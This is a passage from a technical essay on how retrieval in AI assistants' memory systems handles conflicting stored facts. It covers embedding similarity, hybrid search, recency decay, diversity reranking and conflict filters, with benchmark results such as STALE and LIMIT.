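Real queries are not random. "Is my ankle up to Sunday's long run?" resembles M3 in exactly the respect in which M1 differs from it, so t is high and the software may well retrieve both memories. But a user who asks that question already remembers the ankle. The scheduled task "write this week's long-run plan" has no mention of the ankle to raise t, and because its wording is the same every week, t stays the same too.

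### Where embedding models put contradictions

The prediction for M1 and M2 depends on contradictory statements having similar embeddings. This is plausible because such statements are about the same subject and often use nearly the same words. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which have a high cosine similarity.

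Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, measured this for facts that a memory system might hold, such as an older record that a service runs on port 8000 and a newer one that it runs on port 8080. The 22 contradictions in the sample had a mean cosine similarity of 0.81 with the original fact. The mean for 32 restatements was 0.80, so contradicting a fact moved the embedding no further, on average, than rephrasing it did. For 22 new facts that neither repeated nor contradicted the original, the mean was 0.48.

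Putting these averages into the formula with s = 0.7 and t = 0 gives a score of 0.57 for a typical contradiction and 0.33 for a typical new fact. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the contradiction is retrieved, as in the invented examples.

The figure of 0.48 calls for caution because the sample is small and Yadav's company sells a memory product designed to deal with outdated facts. More importantly, "new" does not mean "in cross-attribute conflict". A sprained ankle and a marathon both involve exercise, so M1 and M3 may be closer than two facts chosen without regard to each other, and 0.48 is at best a rough guide to such pairs.

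Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, studied software that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. In one pair of otherwise similar sentences, "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug", and the cosine similarity was 0.96. The software was supposed to flag rewrites that scored below 0.60, but it missed all 56 of the changes in meaning that Frias tried because each scored at least 0.83.

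That is a serious failure for a safety check, but it would help a system retrieve both sides of a conflict together. If a query has cosine 0.7 with one of the drug instructions, its cosine with the other is at least 0.47, however the query is worded.

Frias attributes the problem to how people write. Reversing an instruction usually changes only a word or two, while restating it faithfully in new words changes nearly all of them. In Frias's examples, the natural reversals shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary with the original, and the full restatements about 6%. In all 180 comparisons between a natural reversal and a full restatement, the reversal's embedding was closer to the original's.

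When Frias compared reversals and restatements with equal word overlap, the reversal instead moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best models separated total reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen reversal, so 0.5 would be guessing. The samples were again small, with ten pairs per group, and were mostly short instructions. Still, the results suggest that embeddings reflect a change from "do" to "don't", but that a change in wording usually has a larger effect.

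So ρ = 0.9 may be too high for M1 and M2. "The user is training for a marathon in October" and "The user has given up running" share only the words "the user". Yadav's contradictions had similarities as low as 0.53, well below the break-even point of 0.71. A system that extracts facts in a uniform style, such as "The user lives in Seattle" and "The user lives in Portland", should produce conflicting memories with very similar embeddings. A system that saves raw chat might hold a remark about living in Seattle and a question about setting up utilities in Portland. Both concern where the user lives, but similarity search could easily retrieve one without the other.

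#### Queries that contain a negation

Another way to test embeddings is to change the query and see whether the ranking changes with it. *NevIR*, a benchmark from 2023, uses pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, and each document has its own matching query. A model passes on a pair if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random ranking would pass 25% of the time, and *NevIR* found that embedding models did worse.

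*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 22.6%, and the best embedding model, GritLM, scored 39.0%. A traditional word-matching method scored 2.0%. The reasoning model o3-mini, which read the query and both documents together, scored 77.3%.

A model can score below chance because it fails a pair whenever it puts the same document first for both queries. A model that always did this would score zero. The low scores therefore suggest that changing what the query asks often doesn't change the order. For example, "Is the user still running?" and "Has the user stopped running?" might produce the same ranking of M1 and M2. That is a problem if the system uses only the top result, but much less so if k is 10 and both memories are retrieved. The benchmark ranks only two documents at a time, so it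 cannot show whether both would be in the top ten results from a full store.

Developers can train embedding models to take more account of negation. Van den Elsen and colleagues raised one model's score from 11.1% to 50.1% by training it on *NevIR* examples, although this made it worse at ranking results for ordinary web searches. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* uses examples generated by a language model for a similar purpose. Greater sensitivity to negation would help in most uses, but it could also move the embeddings of contradictory memories apart, so that a query matching one would be less likely to retrieve the other. *SparseCL* (2024) instead trained embeddings specifically to find contradictions of a given text. A memory system could use a similar method to look for memories that contradict the ones it retrieves.

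#### Similar memories that do not conflict

Memories can have very similar embeddings without conflicting. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives the example of two true statements about the cancer drug erlotinib, one reporting how strongly it inhibits the protein EGFR and the other how strongly it inhibits HER2. Their embeddings are nearly identical.

Retrieval returns only k memories, so memories like these can displace one another. A user's store might hold a dozen race results, all worded alike. If k is ten, a question about racing could retrieve ten of them and leave out the memory that the user has stopped running.

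In *When to Forget* (2026), a simulated agent's queries about the programming language Python kept retrieving both a specialist memory and a similar "hitchhiker" memory over 3,000 episodes. The agent also kept a running score of each memory's usefulness, and the two ended up with nearly the same score. These memories did not contradict each other, but the experiment supports the general point that similar memories are retrieved together.

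### When the wording of a query favours one side

Even when two conflicting memories are close, small differences in score matter near the cut-off. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) identifies four features that raise a document's score without making it more informative. As *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) defines them, retrievers favour:

- documents that use the query's exact words over paraphrases
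- short documents over long ones with the same evidence
- documents with the relevant information near the beginning
- documents that mention the key names several times

The preference for exact words would help M1 whenever the user says "marathon", because M2 doesn't contain that word. A question such as "Is my marathon plan on track?" gives M1 an advantage even though M2 is the memory that would change the answer. This advantage is a negative value of t in the formula. The preference for early information matters more in systems that save whole messages. If a user writes three paragraphs about shoes and adds at the end that they have given up running, the correction is where retrieval is most likely to miss it.

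A further bias comes from what the embedding model learned in training. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) compared pairs of sentences that were identical except for the answer they gave to a factual question. In all eight retrievers tested, the more strongly the underlying language model favored one answer, the more the retriever tended to score the sentence containing it above the other, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52. The correlation remained positive, at 0.13 to 0.30, even when the sentence with the favored answer was about a different relationship from the one in the question.

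Avigad and colleagues point out that this could bring up stale answers when facts change. Their test used public facts, whereas no embedding model has learned where a particular user lives. A model may still score more plausible answers higher. If a user switches from Python to a much less popular language, a search for their favourite language might rank the old memory first because Python is a more common answer. Whether the effect is large enough to matter in personal stores is an open question.

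The choice of embedding model can also determine which of two conflicting memories is retrieved. In *MemDelta* (2026), replacing a smaller embedding model with a larger one, with nothing else changed, raised a memory system's accuracy from 47.2% to 53.4%. One question was about the length of the user's daily commute, which was 45 minutes each way. The smaller model retrieved a passage from a different context that mentioned "an hour each way", and the system answered wrongly. The larger model retrieved the right passage. However, it did worse on questions about the assistant's own statements, so it would not necessarily be better at finding a promise like M4.

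### Keyword search and hybrid search

Keyword search scores a memory by the words it shares with the query, usually giving more weight to rare words. The standard formula is BM25. For the query "write this week's long-run plan", keyword search would find M4, the promise to send a long-run plan, but would be unlikely to return M1. M3 shares no useful words with the query.

Keyword search works better with names, numbers and technical terms. If two memories give different deadlines for Project Falcon, a query that mentions Falcon will match both on that rare word. Keyword search therefore retrieves conflicting memories together when they use the same name for something, and tends to separate them when they describe it differently.

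Embeddings are less affected by changes in wording than character matching is. *Entity-Collision* (2026) compared embeddings with a method that matches sequences of three characters. Both methods improved retrieval when the stored facts all followed one sentence template. When the templates varied, embeddings still improved retrieval, but character matching no longer did in the two largest settings.

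Hybrid search adds the two kinds of score together. For example, a developer might use

score = 0.7 × cosine similarity + 0.3 × keyword score

with the keyword score scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose the query is "Is my marathon plan on track?" and the store also contains a memory about marathon shoes. The numbers here are again invented.

| Memory | Cosine | Keyword score | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|
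| M1: training for a marathon | 0.70 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Bought marathon shoes in May | 0.55 | 1 | 0.69 |
| M2: has given up running | 0.63 | 0 | 0.44 |
| M3: sprained ankle | 0.21 | 0 | 0.15 |

M2 ranks second on cosine similarity alone, but the memory about the shoes overtakes it in the hybrid ranking. With k = 2, the model would then read about the marathon and the shoes but not that the user has stopped running. If M2 had been "The user has dropped out of the October marathon", it would also have received the keyword bonus and stayed second. Hybrid search can therefore make conflicting memories more likely to be retrieved together when they share wording and less likely when they don't.

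Neither kind of score is much help with M3, because the connection between an ankle and a marathon depends on knowing what ankles are for. A language model knows this, so one remedy is to retrieve far more memories than needed and have a model choose among them. Wikum and colleagues describe this kind of re-ranking as common in modern systems. In a store of 500 memories, a shortlist of 100 has a reasonable chance of including the ankle. The model doing the choosing would also have to treat an injury as relevant to a running plan. (Some systems adjust the ranking for recency or variety too, which can move either side of a conflict up or down.)

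### Does the number of dimensions limit what a query can retrieve?

So far the problem has been that a particular query lands in the wrong place. There may also be sets of memories that no query can retrieve together, because an embedding has a limited number of dimensions. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a limit exists.

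Suppose a store has n documents, and every possible set of k documents should be the top k for some query. There are C(n, k) such sets, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose also that the documents in the set must beat all the others by a score of at least 2γ, so that small errors don't upset the ranking. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Two queries that return different sets must be at least 2γ apart, since otherwise the scores could not change enough between them.
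2. Draw a ball of radius γ around each query. The balls do not overlap.
3. All the balls fit inside one larger ball of radius 1 + γ, because every query has length 1.
4. In d dimensions, the larger ball has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so it has room for at most that many.

This gives C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, or

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

For 3,000 memories, k = 10 and γ = 0.1, the minimum is 28 dimensions. Common embedding models have between several hundred and about 4,000, so this bound does not constrain a personal store. It does become a constraint if k is very large, since 10,000 documents and k = 1,000 require at least 1,354 dimensions.

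A lower bound doesn't show that 28 dimensions would be enough, so Weller and colleagues also ran a best-case experiment for k = 2. They used no text, and let an optimiser move the query and document vectors freely to try to make every pair of documents the top two for some query. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until the optimiser failed, and called that point the critical size.

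| Dimensions | Critical number of documents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 47 | Measured |
| 45 | 626 | Measured |
| 768 | 1.7 million | Extrapolated |
| 1,024 | 4 million | Extrapolated |
| 4,096 | 250 million | Extrapolated |

According to the curve used for these extrapolations, 3,000 documents require about 85 dimensions. This is three times the lower bound above, even though k is only 2, but far fewer than ordinary models provide.

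Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that the number of dimensions needed for the best possible margin grows in proportion to k log(n/k), where n is the size of the collection. For a fixed k, that number grows only with the logarithm of n, so the limit looks less serious even for very large collections, provided that k stays small.

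#### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues then built a dataset called LIMIT to test real models. Its 50,000 documents list things that invented people like, and its 1,000 queries have the form "Who likes apples?" Exactly two documents answer each query. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, and almost every possible pair of those documents is the answer to some query. A smaller version contains only those 46.

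The results were remarkably poor for such easy questions. The table gives recall, the share of correct documents that each method found.

| Method | 50,000 documents, top 100 | 46 documents, top 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Gemini Embeddings | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Promptriever | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 keyword search | 93.6% | 97.8% |

The first three methods use one embedding per document. GTE-ModernColBERT uses many, one for each piece of a word, and compares them separately. Garg and Shiragur (2026) prove in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some tasks a single embedding would have to be exponentially large, while a modest set of embeddings is enough. Keyword search did best, but mainly because the queries and documents used the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version with synonyms,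 the keyword search score fell by almost 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 documents at once, answered every query correctly.

The embedding models fail even on the small version, which has 46 documents. Twelve dimensions are enough for that many documents, and these models have thousands, so the limit Weller and colleagues proved can't be the main explanation for the models' failures.

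Wikum and colleagues looked for the cause by testing documents and queries separately. For 20 datasets, including LIMIT, they kept a model's document embeddings fixed and calculated the best possible query vectors. These gave recall above 95% on nearly all the datasets, so the document embeddings were good enough. The problem was in the models' own query encoders, which rarely got recall above 50% and often stayed below 25%. Training did not fix this on LIMIT, where a Qwen3 model learned the training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the correct documents for new ones.

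The limit on dimensions doesn't matter for a personal store of a few thousand memories. The weakness in query encoding might matter, since it showed up with only 46 documents. But each LIMIT document lists dozens of unrelated likes, which are hard to fit into one embedding. A store of single facts, such as "The user likes apples", should be easier to search than one that keeps long chunks of chat.

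The same distinction applies to the marathon and ankle memories. For any two memories, a query vector halfway between them has cosine √((1+ρ)/2) with both. With ρ = 0.3 this is 0.81, well above the cut-off, so the geometry allows a single query to retrieve both M1 and M3. But the encoder would have to produce that vector from "write this week's long-run plan", which has no mention of injuries. An agent could get both memories by running a second search for health problems before it writes any exercise plan, if its developer builds in that search or the model itself initiates it.

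## Recency, importance and diversity in ranking

Developers often score a memory not only by its similarity to the query but also by how recently the system stored or used it, how important it seems, and how much it repeats memories already chosen. These additional terms can reverse the effect of similarity alone. A diversity term can keep the system from retrieving M1 (the marathon) and M2 (the decision to give up running) together, and a recency term can make it retrieve the memory of the sprained ankle when writing a running plan, at least for a while.

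### The Generative Agents formula

Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built a simulated village whose characters were run by a language model. Each character had a log of everything it saw and did. The log was too long for the model's context, so the software scored every entry with a weighted sum:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

All three weights were 1, and the software scaled each term to run from 0 to 1 across the log. It then gave the model as many of the top-scoring memories as would fit.

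Relevance was cosine similarity. For importance, a language model rated each memory from 1 to 10 when the software created it. "Cleaning up the room" got a 2 and "asking your crush out on a date" an 8. Recency was 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory, rather than since it created the memory.

| Time since last retrieval | Recency before scaling |
|---|---|
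| 7 days | 0.43 |
| 30 days | 0.027 |
| 90 days | 0.00002 |

These are days in the game. A developer who applied the same factor to real hours would get a half-life of just under six days, which is too short to help with many real conflicts. If nothing has retrieved M1 since March or M2 since June, both have a recency of roughly zero by October, and the recency term no longer favours the newer memory.

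Importance does not depend on the query, so it can raise the rank of M3 (the ankle) even when M3 has little similarity to the query. Suppose M3 has a relevance of 0.21 and an importance of 0.8, and a memory about marathon shoes has 0.55 and 0.2. The two scores add up to 1.01 for M3 and 0.75 for the shoes, so M3 ranks higher if recency is equal. But if the model had rated the sprain's importance at 0.4, M3 would have ranked lower. The rating also stays fixed. A promise to send running plans probably looked mundane in April, and the software doesn't raise its importance when the user gets hurt in June.

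### Each retrieval restarts the clock

Measuring recency from a memory's last use creates a feedback loop. Suppose the software retrieves M1 during the June conversation in which the user gives up running, then stores M2, so both memories start with the same recency. After that, a query that slightly favours M1 arrives once a week, and only one of the two memories can be retrieved each time. The scores in the table are the sum of similarity and unscaled recency, assuming equal importance.

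| Week | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 + 0.43 = 1.13 | 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.70 + 0.43 = 1.13 | 0.63 + 0.19 = 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.70 + 0.43 = 1.13 | 0.63 + 0.08 = 0.71 |

In the first week, M1 scores slightly higher than M2 and is retrieved, which resets its recency score, while M2's recency score keeps falling. By the third week, M1's recency score is 0.35 higher than M2's, so the system would return M1 even for a query whose similarity score favours M2 by 0.3.

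This loop does not favour the true memory. If the first query had been worded to suit M2, the same arithmetic would have entrenched M2. If there had been room for both, both recency clocks would have reset at the same time, and the two memories would have tended to keep being retrieved together. The loop makes whatever happened first more likely to happen again, which is how a chance miss could become the kind of systematic miss that the separation hypothesis requires.

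Restarting the clock at each retrieval can also help the user. Suppose the user sprains an ankle three days before the Sunday planning task. M3 scores 0.21 + 0.70 = 0.91 and ranks above the shoe memory, which has not been retrieved for a month and scores 0.58. The following Sunday, M3 still ranks higher, by 0.64 to 0.56, because the first retrieval restarted its clock. If the clock had run from creation, M3 would have ranked below the shoe memory.

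### Time decay in current frameworks

Several widely used frameworks now offer time decay, but they differ on the clock and on how much it counts.

LangChain's *How to use a time-weighted vector store retriever* describes a retriever in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. It ranks documents by similarity plus a recency term, (1 − decay rate)^h, where h is the number of hours since the document was last accessed. In its example, the store holds "hello world", last accessed the day before, and "hello foo", which is new. With a decay rate of 0.999, a search for "hello world" returns "hello foo". The default decay rate is much lower, at 0.01, but it still halves the recency term in less than three days.

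CrewAI's *Memory*, written for a framework that runs teams of agents, describes a weighted sum much like the one in *Generative Agents*. OpenClaw's *Memory search*, written for an open-source personal agent, cites *Generative Agents* as its model but multiplies the terms instead of adding them. An earlier version of *Memory search* listed decay as optional, but decay is now on by default. Redis' *Recency Boost* describes a memory server that tracks both when a memory was created and when it was last accessed. Mem0's *Memory Decay* multiplies each score by a factor between 0.3 and 1.5 that depends on how the memory has been used.

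| System | Weight of time in the score | Half-life | Clock runs from | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Equal to similarity | 69 hours | Last access | Only in this retriever |
| CrewAI | 30% | 30 days | Creation | Yes |
| Redis | 20% | 30 days and 7 days | Creation and last access | Yes |
| OpenClaw | Multiplies the score | 30 days | Date of the note | Yes |
| Mem0 | Multiplies by 0.3 to 1.5 | Not given | Recent accesses | No |

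The feedback loop can occur in LangChain, Redis and Mem0, but not in CrewAI or in OpenClaw's dated notes. Redis and Mem0 count a memory as accessed whenever it appears in search results, even if the reply doesn't use it. The Redis documentation lists the resulting "momentum" as a feature.

Mem0's decay can keep a memory out of the results, although Mem0 describes it as a soft bias and never a filter because it cannot reduce a score to zero. The software reorders a larger pool of candidates before it cuts the list to the top k. A memory that ranked eighth on similarity can therefore fall to fifteenth, and if k is ten, the model won't read it.

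### Outdated facts and old facts that are still true

Decay is useful when it keeps the outdated M1 from being retrieved alongside M2. The user gets a sensible answer, although the model never resolves the conflict. But the decay score depends only on dates, so it can also exclude old facts that are still true, and there are many of these.

Take a nut allergy that the user mentioned once, nine months ago. With CrewAI's default weights, a similarity of 0.6 and an importance of 0.9, it scores

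0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.48

A remark from yesterday about a nice restaurant, with the same similarity and an importance of 0.2, scores 0.63. The allergy memory would need a similarity of just over 0.90 to rank above it.

Redis gives an example with three food preferences. The user prefers Italian (stored 30 days ago and never accessed), likes Thai, and wants to try Mediterranean (stored two days ago and accessed today). The default settings rank Mediterranean first and Italian last. None of these preferences contradicts another, but purely because of its dates, Italian needs about 0.16 more similarity than Mediterranean to match its score.

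Shi, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Memories Are Equal*, measured both effects. They had GPT-5 turn 53 biomedical papers into simulated twelve-week projects, with team decisions and individual lab notes, and planted 621 conflicts in them. These are the results on one of their two datasets, about acute lung injury:

| Method | Share of top five that was outdated | Team decisions found in top five | Score on questions about decisions |
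|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 45.8% | 51.9% | 41.7 |
| Only the most recent memories | 23.8% | 49.1% | 47.0 |
| Relevance, recency and importance | 32.8% | 64.7% | 52.1 |

Keeping only recent memories nearly halved the share of outdated ones, but it missed slightly over half of the team's decisions. The three-term score, modelled on *Generative Agents*, retrieved more outdated memories but gave better answers. Its importance term may have favoured team decisions, though the comparison doesn't isolate that term. The other dataset showed the same pattern. Both datasets are simulations, with test questions drawn from only five papers each, so the pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

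One remedy is to exempt some memories from decay. OpenClaw does this for curated files such as MEMORY.md and USER.md, so an allergy recorded there keeps its full weight. But the exemption can also favor a mistake over its correction. Suppose M1, the mistake, is in MEMORY.md, and the agent recorded M2, the correction, only in a daily note in early June. By early October, four half-lives later, M2 has a sixteenth of its original weight, while M1 still has its full weight. M2 remains eligible because OpenClaw applies its minimum score before decay, but it could easily rank too low to be returned.

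### Maximal marginal relevance

A search over repetitive material can return ten versions of the same thing. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed *maximal marginal relevance* (MMR) to prevent this. The software chooses the most relevant item first. It then keeps choosing whichever remaining item m has the highest value of

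λ × sim(m, q) − (1 − λ) × max sim(m, s)

where q is the query and the maximum is over the items s already chosen. With λ = 1 this is ordinary ranking, and lower values penalise an item more for resembling one already on the list. (OpenSearch, a search engine, swaps the two weights, so there a high λ means more diversity.)

The calculation below uses λ = 0.5 and, as before, invented similarities. The software has already chosen M1, which has a query similarity of 0.70.

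| Memory | Similarity to query | Similarity to M1 | MMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated memory | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| M3: sprained ankle | 0.21 | 0.3 | −0.045 |
| M2: has given up running | 0.63 | 0.9 | −0.135 |

Similarity alone would have ranked M2 second, but MMR ranks it last and puts the unrelated memory second. MMR can therefore separate the same-attribute conflicts that similarity search brings together. It handles cross-attribute conflicts slightly better, since M3 now outranks M2, but only if M3 is already on the list of candidates.

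The method assumes that an item very similar to one already chosen adds little. This is reasonable for news stories, which repeat a lot of background, but a contradiction of M1 is about the most useful thing the model could read next. Embeddings can't reliably distinguish contradictions from restatements. In Yadav's measurements, both were equally close to the original fact. With the same query, Yadav's average similarities give a score of −0.12 for a typical contradiction and −0.07 for a typical new fact, so the formula again ranks the new fact higher.

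How often this happens depends on λ. In the example, M2 keeps second place if λ is above about 0.75. By default, LangChain's *max_marginal_relevance_search* uses the same equal weights as the example (λ = 0.5) and chooses four results from 20 candidates. Zep, a commercial memory service, offers MMR as an option, and its *Searching the Graph* describes 0.5 as balanced.

OpenClaw applies MMR by default with λ = 0.7, which would also displace M2 if it compared embeddings. It compares words instead, dividing the number of words two snippets share by the number of different words in both. M1 and M2 share only "the" and "user" out of 13 words, so the penalty is tiny and M2 stays in second place with 0.40. "The user lives in Seattle" and "The user lives in Portland" share four words out of six. With the same query similarities, the second city would score 0.24, and an unrelated memory with no words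 in common would beat it with 0.28. Word overlap therefore spares conflicts in different words and penalises those in nearly the same words. (OpenClaw searches chunks of notes, and the surrounding text would usually dilute the overlap.)

### How many memories to pass on

Decay and diversity matter most for memories near the cut-off. A developer who doesn't want to fine-tune them can simply raise k.

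Abtahi, Rahnema and colleagues (2026), in *Memanto*, argue for this. They found that their memory product answered more questions in the LongMemEval benchmark correctly as they let more through:

| Maximum number of chunks | Minimum relevance score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 56.6% |
| 40 | 0.10 | 77.0% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 85.0% |

The gain isn't all due to k, because they lowered the minimum score at the same time, and new prompts contributed 2.2 points between the second and third rows. Accuracy levelled off above about 60 chunks. The errors that remained at 40 chunks usually occurred because the search had failed to retrieve a mostly irrelevant chunk that contained a crucial sentence. The extra text did not confuse the model. They conclude that a modern language model is better at ignoring irrelevant memories than a search engine is at excluding them.

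This seems right for questions with one answer buried in a long history. Memanto stores raw conversation, which makes that problem worse, and a store of single facts might gain less. Abtahi and colleagues also acknowledge that neither of the benchmarks they used systematically tests contradictory memories. A model that copes well with 90 irrelevant chunks may still mishandle two relevant ones that disagree. (Benchmarks with planted conflicts give a more direct measure of what a larger k does to co-retrieval.)

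When memories are single sentences, token use is a weak reason not to retrieve more of them, since hundreds fit easily into a large context. It matters more for long chunks. Retrieving 40 chunks instead of 10 used about four times as many tokens in Memanto, and a hundred 500-token chunks would fill a quarter of a 200,000-token context.

Some systems limit the length of the retrieved text instead of the number of memories. Zep fills a block of 2,500 characters by default, starting with the top-ranked results. This holds about 30 statements of 80 characters, or far fewer if a long summary ranks near the top. The maximum is 50,000 characters, enough for about 600 such statements, so the ranking would hardly matter for a store smaller than that.

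### Filters that remove one side

Even when both sides of a conflict are retrieved, the model may read only one. HiCoMER, the system that Shi and colleagues built, tests retrieved memories for contradictions just before the model answers. If two contradict each other, it keeps the one with the higher priority:

P(m) = α × team + β × valid + γ × time

Here "team" is 1 for a team decision and 0 for an individual's note, "valid" is 1 if the system still considers the memory valid, and "time" is higher the more recently the system last revised the memory. All weights are positive. If two contradictory memories have equal priority, both stay.

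In one example, the team decides in week 4 to discontinue a compound because of toxicity, while a lab log from the same week describes preparing it for further tests. Someone asks whether to run the follow-up experiment. If the search retrieves both records and they still conflict, the filter drops the log and the model reads only the decision.

That outcome is right only because the team was right. If the team had decided to continue and the lab log had reported the toxicity, the filter would have removed the warning, because HiCoMER favors team memories in such conflicts. The model would then have recommended the experiment without any sign that someone had objected.

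It is also unclear how much the filter contributes, because Shi and colleagues removed it only together with the rest of the answering module. That lowered the score on decision questions from 64.6 to 56.5.

A filter like this resolves the conflict in the program, before the memories reach the model. M1 and M2 are both individual memories and both still marked valid, so it would keep whichever the system had revised more recently, presumably M2. Both memories would appear in a log of the search results, which would make this a case of co-retrieval, but only M2 would appear in a log of the context. The model could then give good advice about exercise, but it couldn't mention that the user had been training for October or ask whether the race is still on.

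M4 would probably be retrieved, because a promise to send running plans doesn't literally contradict having given up running. The model would have both memories in its context but would still have to infer that it should stop sending the plans.

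## How often both sides of a conflict are retrieved: two benchmark studies

Two benchmarks from May 2026 recorded both what memory systems retrieved after a stored fact had gone out of date and what the model then answered. STALE, by Chao and colleagues, plants conflicts that the user never points out. MEME, by Jung and colleagues, changes one fact and asks about another that depends on it. Their results, together with some later studies, suggest that search usually returns both sides of a same-attribute conflict. It often, though far from always, misses one side of a cross-attribute conflict.

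### 400 conflicts that the user never mentions

STALE has 400 scenarios, split evenly between same-attribute and cross-attribute conflicts. For each scenario, one language model wrote an old statement by an invented user, and another wrote a later statement that implicitly conflicts with it. Human reviewers checked and edited the results. Each statement appears in its own short chat, and the two chats are placed among 48 unrelated ones. The complete history averages about 152,000 tokens.

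Each scenario has three questions, making 1,200 questions in total. In one version of the cycling example, the user later complains about another six weeks in a leg cast.

- The direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work.
- The false-premise question takes the cycling for granted and asks for a new scenic route.
- The everyday request comes from the user, who needs to get to a meeting at the office and mentions neither the bike nor the leg.

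A language model marked the answers. It agreed with human markers on 95.8% of a sample of 240, and most of its errors came from marking too strictly.

| Conflict and question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | LightMem | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-attribute, direct | 92.0% | 76.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 35.0% | 30.0% |
| Same-attribute, false premise | 30.0% | 4.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
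| Same-attribute, everyday | 71.0% | 39.0% | 42.0% | 23.5% | 29.0% | 11.0% |
| Cross-attribute, direct | 69.0% | 42.0% | 25.0% | 21.5% | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| Cross-attribute, false premise | 14.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Cross-attribute, everyday | 55.0% | 23.0% | 23.5% | 7.5% | 17.0% | 1.5% |
| Overall | 55.2% | 31.3% | 22.4% | 17.8% | 15.7% | 8.7% |

Four other models (GPT-5.4-nano, Qwen3.5-9B, MiniMax-M2.5 and Llama-3.3-70B) scored between 3% and 15% overall. Four other memory systems (Zep, LiCoMemory, A-mem and Mem0) scored between 5% and 8%. The same team's prototype, CUPMem, which revises old memories when new ones arrive, scored 68.0%.

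LightMem is a memory system, but the other five columns show results for models that had the history in their context. (When the history was too long, the researchers cut unrelated chats and kept the two relevant ones.) Retrieval could not have separated conflicting memories for these models, yet the best of them got almost half the questions wrong. So a low score on STALE is not evidence that retrieval kept the memories apart.

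Scores on the cross-attribute half have since risen a lot. *TRACE* (2026) tests a method for tracking which memories are still valid. With a Gemini model, the method scored about 91% and 90% on two groups of 64 scenarios, including over 90% on the false-premise questions. In the original study, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on the cross-attribute questions.

### What LightMem retrieved

Chao and colleagues also checked which memories LightMem passed to the model, using GPT-4o-mini and the top 20 memories for each question. The third row below is the second row divided by the first.

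| | Direct | False premise | Everyday |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence retrieved | 77.5% | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Old and new both retrieved | 71.0% | 70.8% | 52.2% |
| Old retrieved too, when new was | 92% | 91% | 77% |
| Old evidence ranked first | 88.2% | 84.5% | 25.5% |
| New evidence ranked first | 5.2% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answer despite new evidence | 56.1% | 99.0% | 78.6% |

The figures in the second row count against the hypothesis that retrieval rarely brings contradictory commitments together. Both sides reached the model for about 71% of the questions that mentioned the old fact, and for just over half of the everyday requests, which mentioned neither side.

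The 92% figure makes co-retrieval look slightly better than it was, because it covers only questions for which LightMem retrieved the new evidence. The old evidence ranked first for 88.2% of direct questions, but LightMem retrieved both sides for only 71.0%. It must therefore have retrieved the old evidence without the new for at least 17% of these questions. It retrieved the new without the old for only 6.5%. So when LightMem retrieved only one side of a conflict, it usually left out the update, which is the more harmful mistake.

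The failure rates come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model would presumably make better use of the same memories. The retrieval rates should depend less on the model, although GPT-4o-mini also wrote the memories that LightMem searched.

#### The two conflict types are pooled

The biggest gap in these figures for testing the separation hypothesis is that they combine both types of conflict, but they still give a lower bound for cross-attribute conflicts. LightMem retrieved both sides for 284 of the 400 direct questions. Even if those included all 200 same-attribute conflicts, the other 84 must have been cross-attribute. So LightMem retrieved both sides of at least 42% of the 200 cross-attribute conflicts when asked directly about the old fact.

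The same calculation is much less informative for everyday requests. LightMem retrieved both sides for 209 of the 400, so it must have done so for at least 9 of the 200 cross-attribute conflicts. In principle, it could have separated the other 191, but only if it retrieved both sides of every same-attribute conflict, and in at least one case it didn't.

#### Twenty memories is a generous limit

In that case, a user had lived in Seattle for years and later mentioned setting up utilities in Austin. When asked directly, the model correctly answered that the user had moved. For a false-premise question about Seattle neighbourhoods, the Seattle memory ranked first and the highest-ranked Austin memory ranked tenth, and the model gave advice about Seattle. With k = 5, it would not have received any Austin memory. The everyday request retrieved nothing about Austin even with k = 20.

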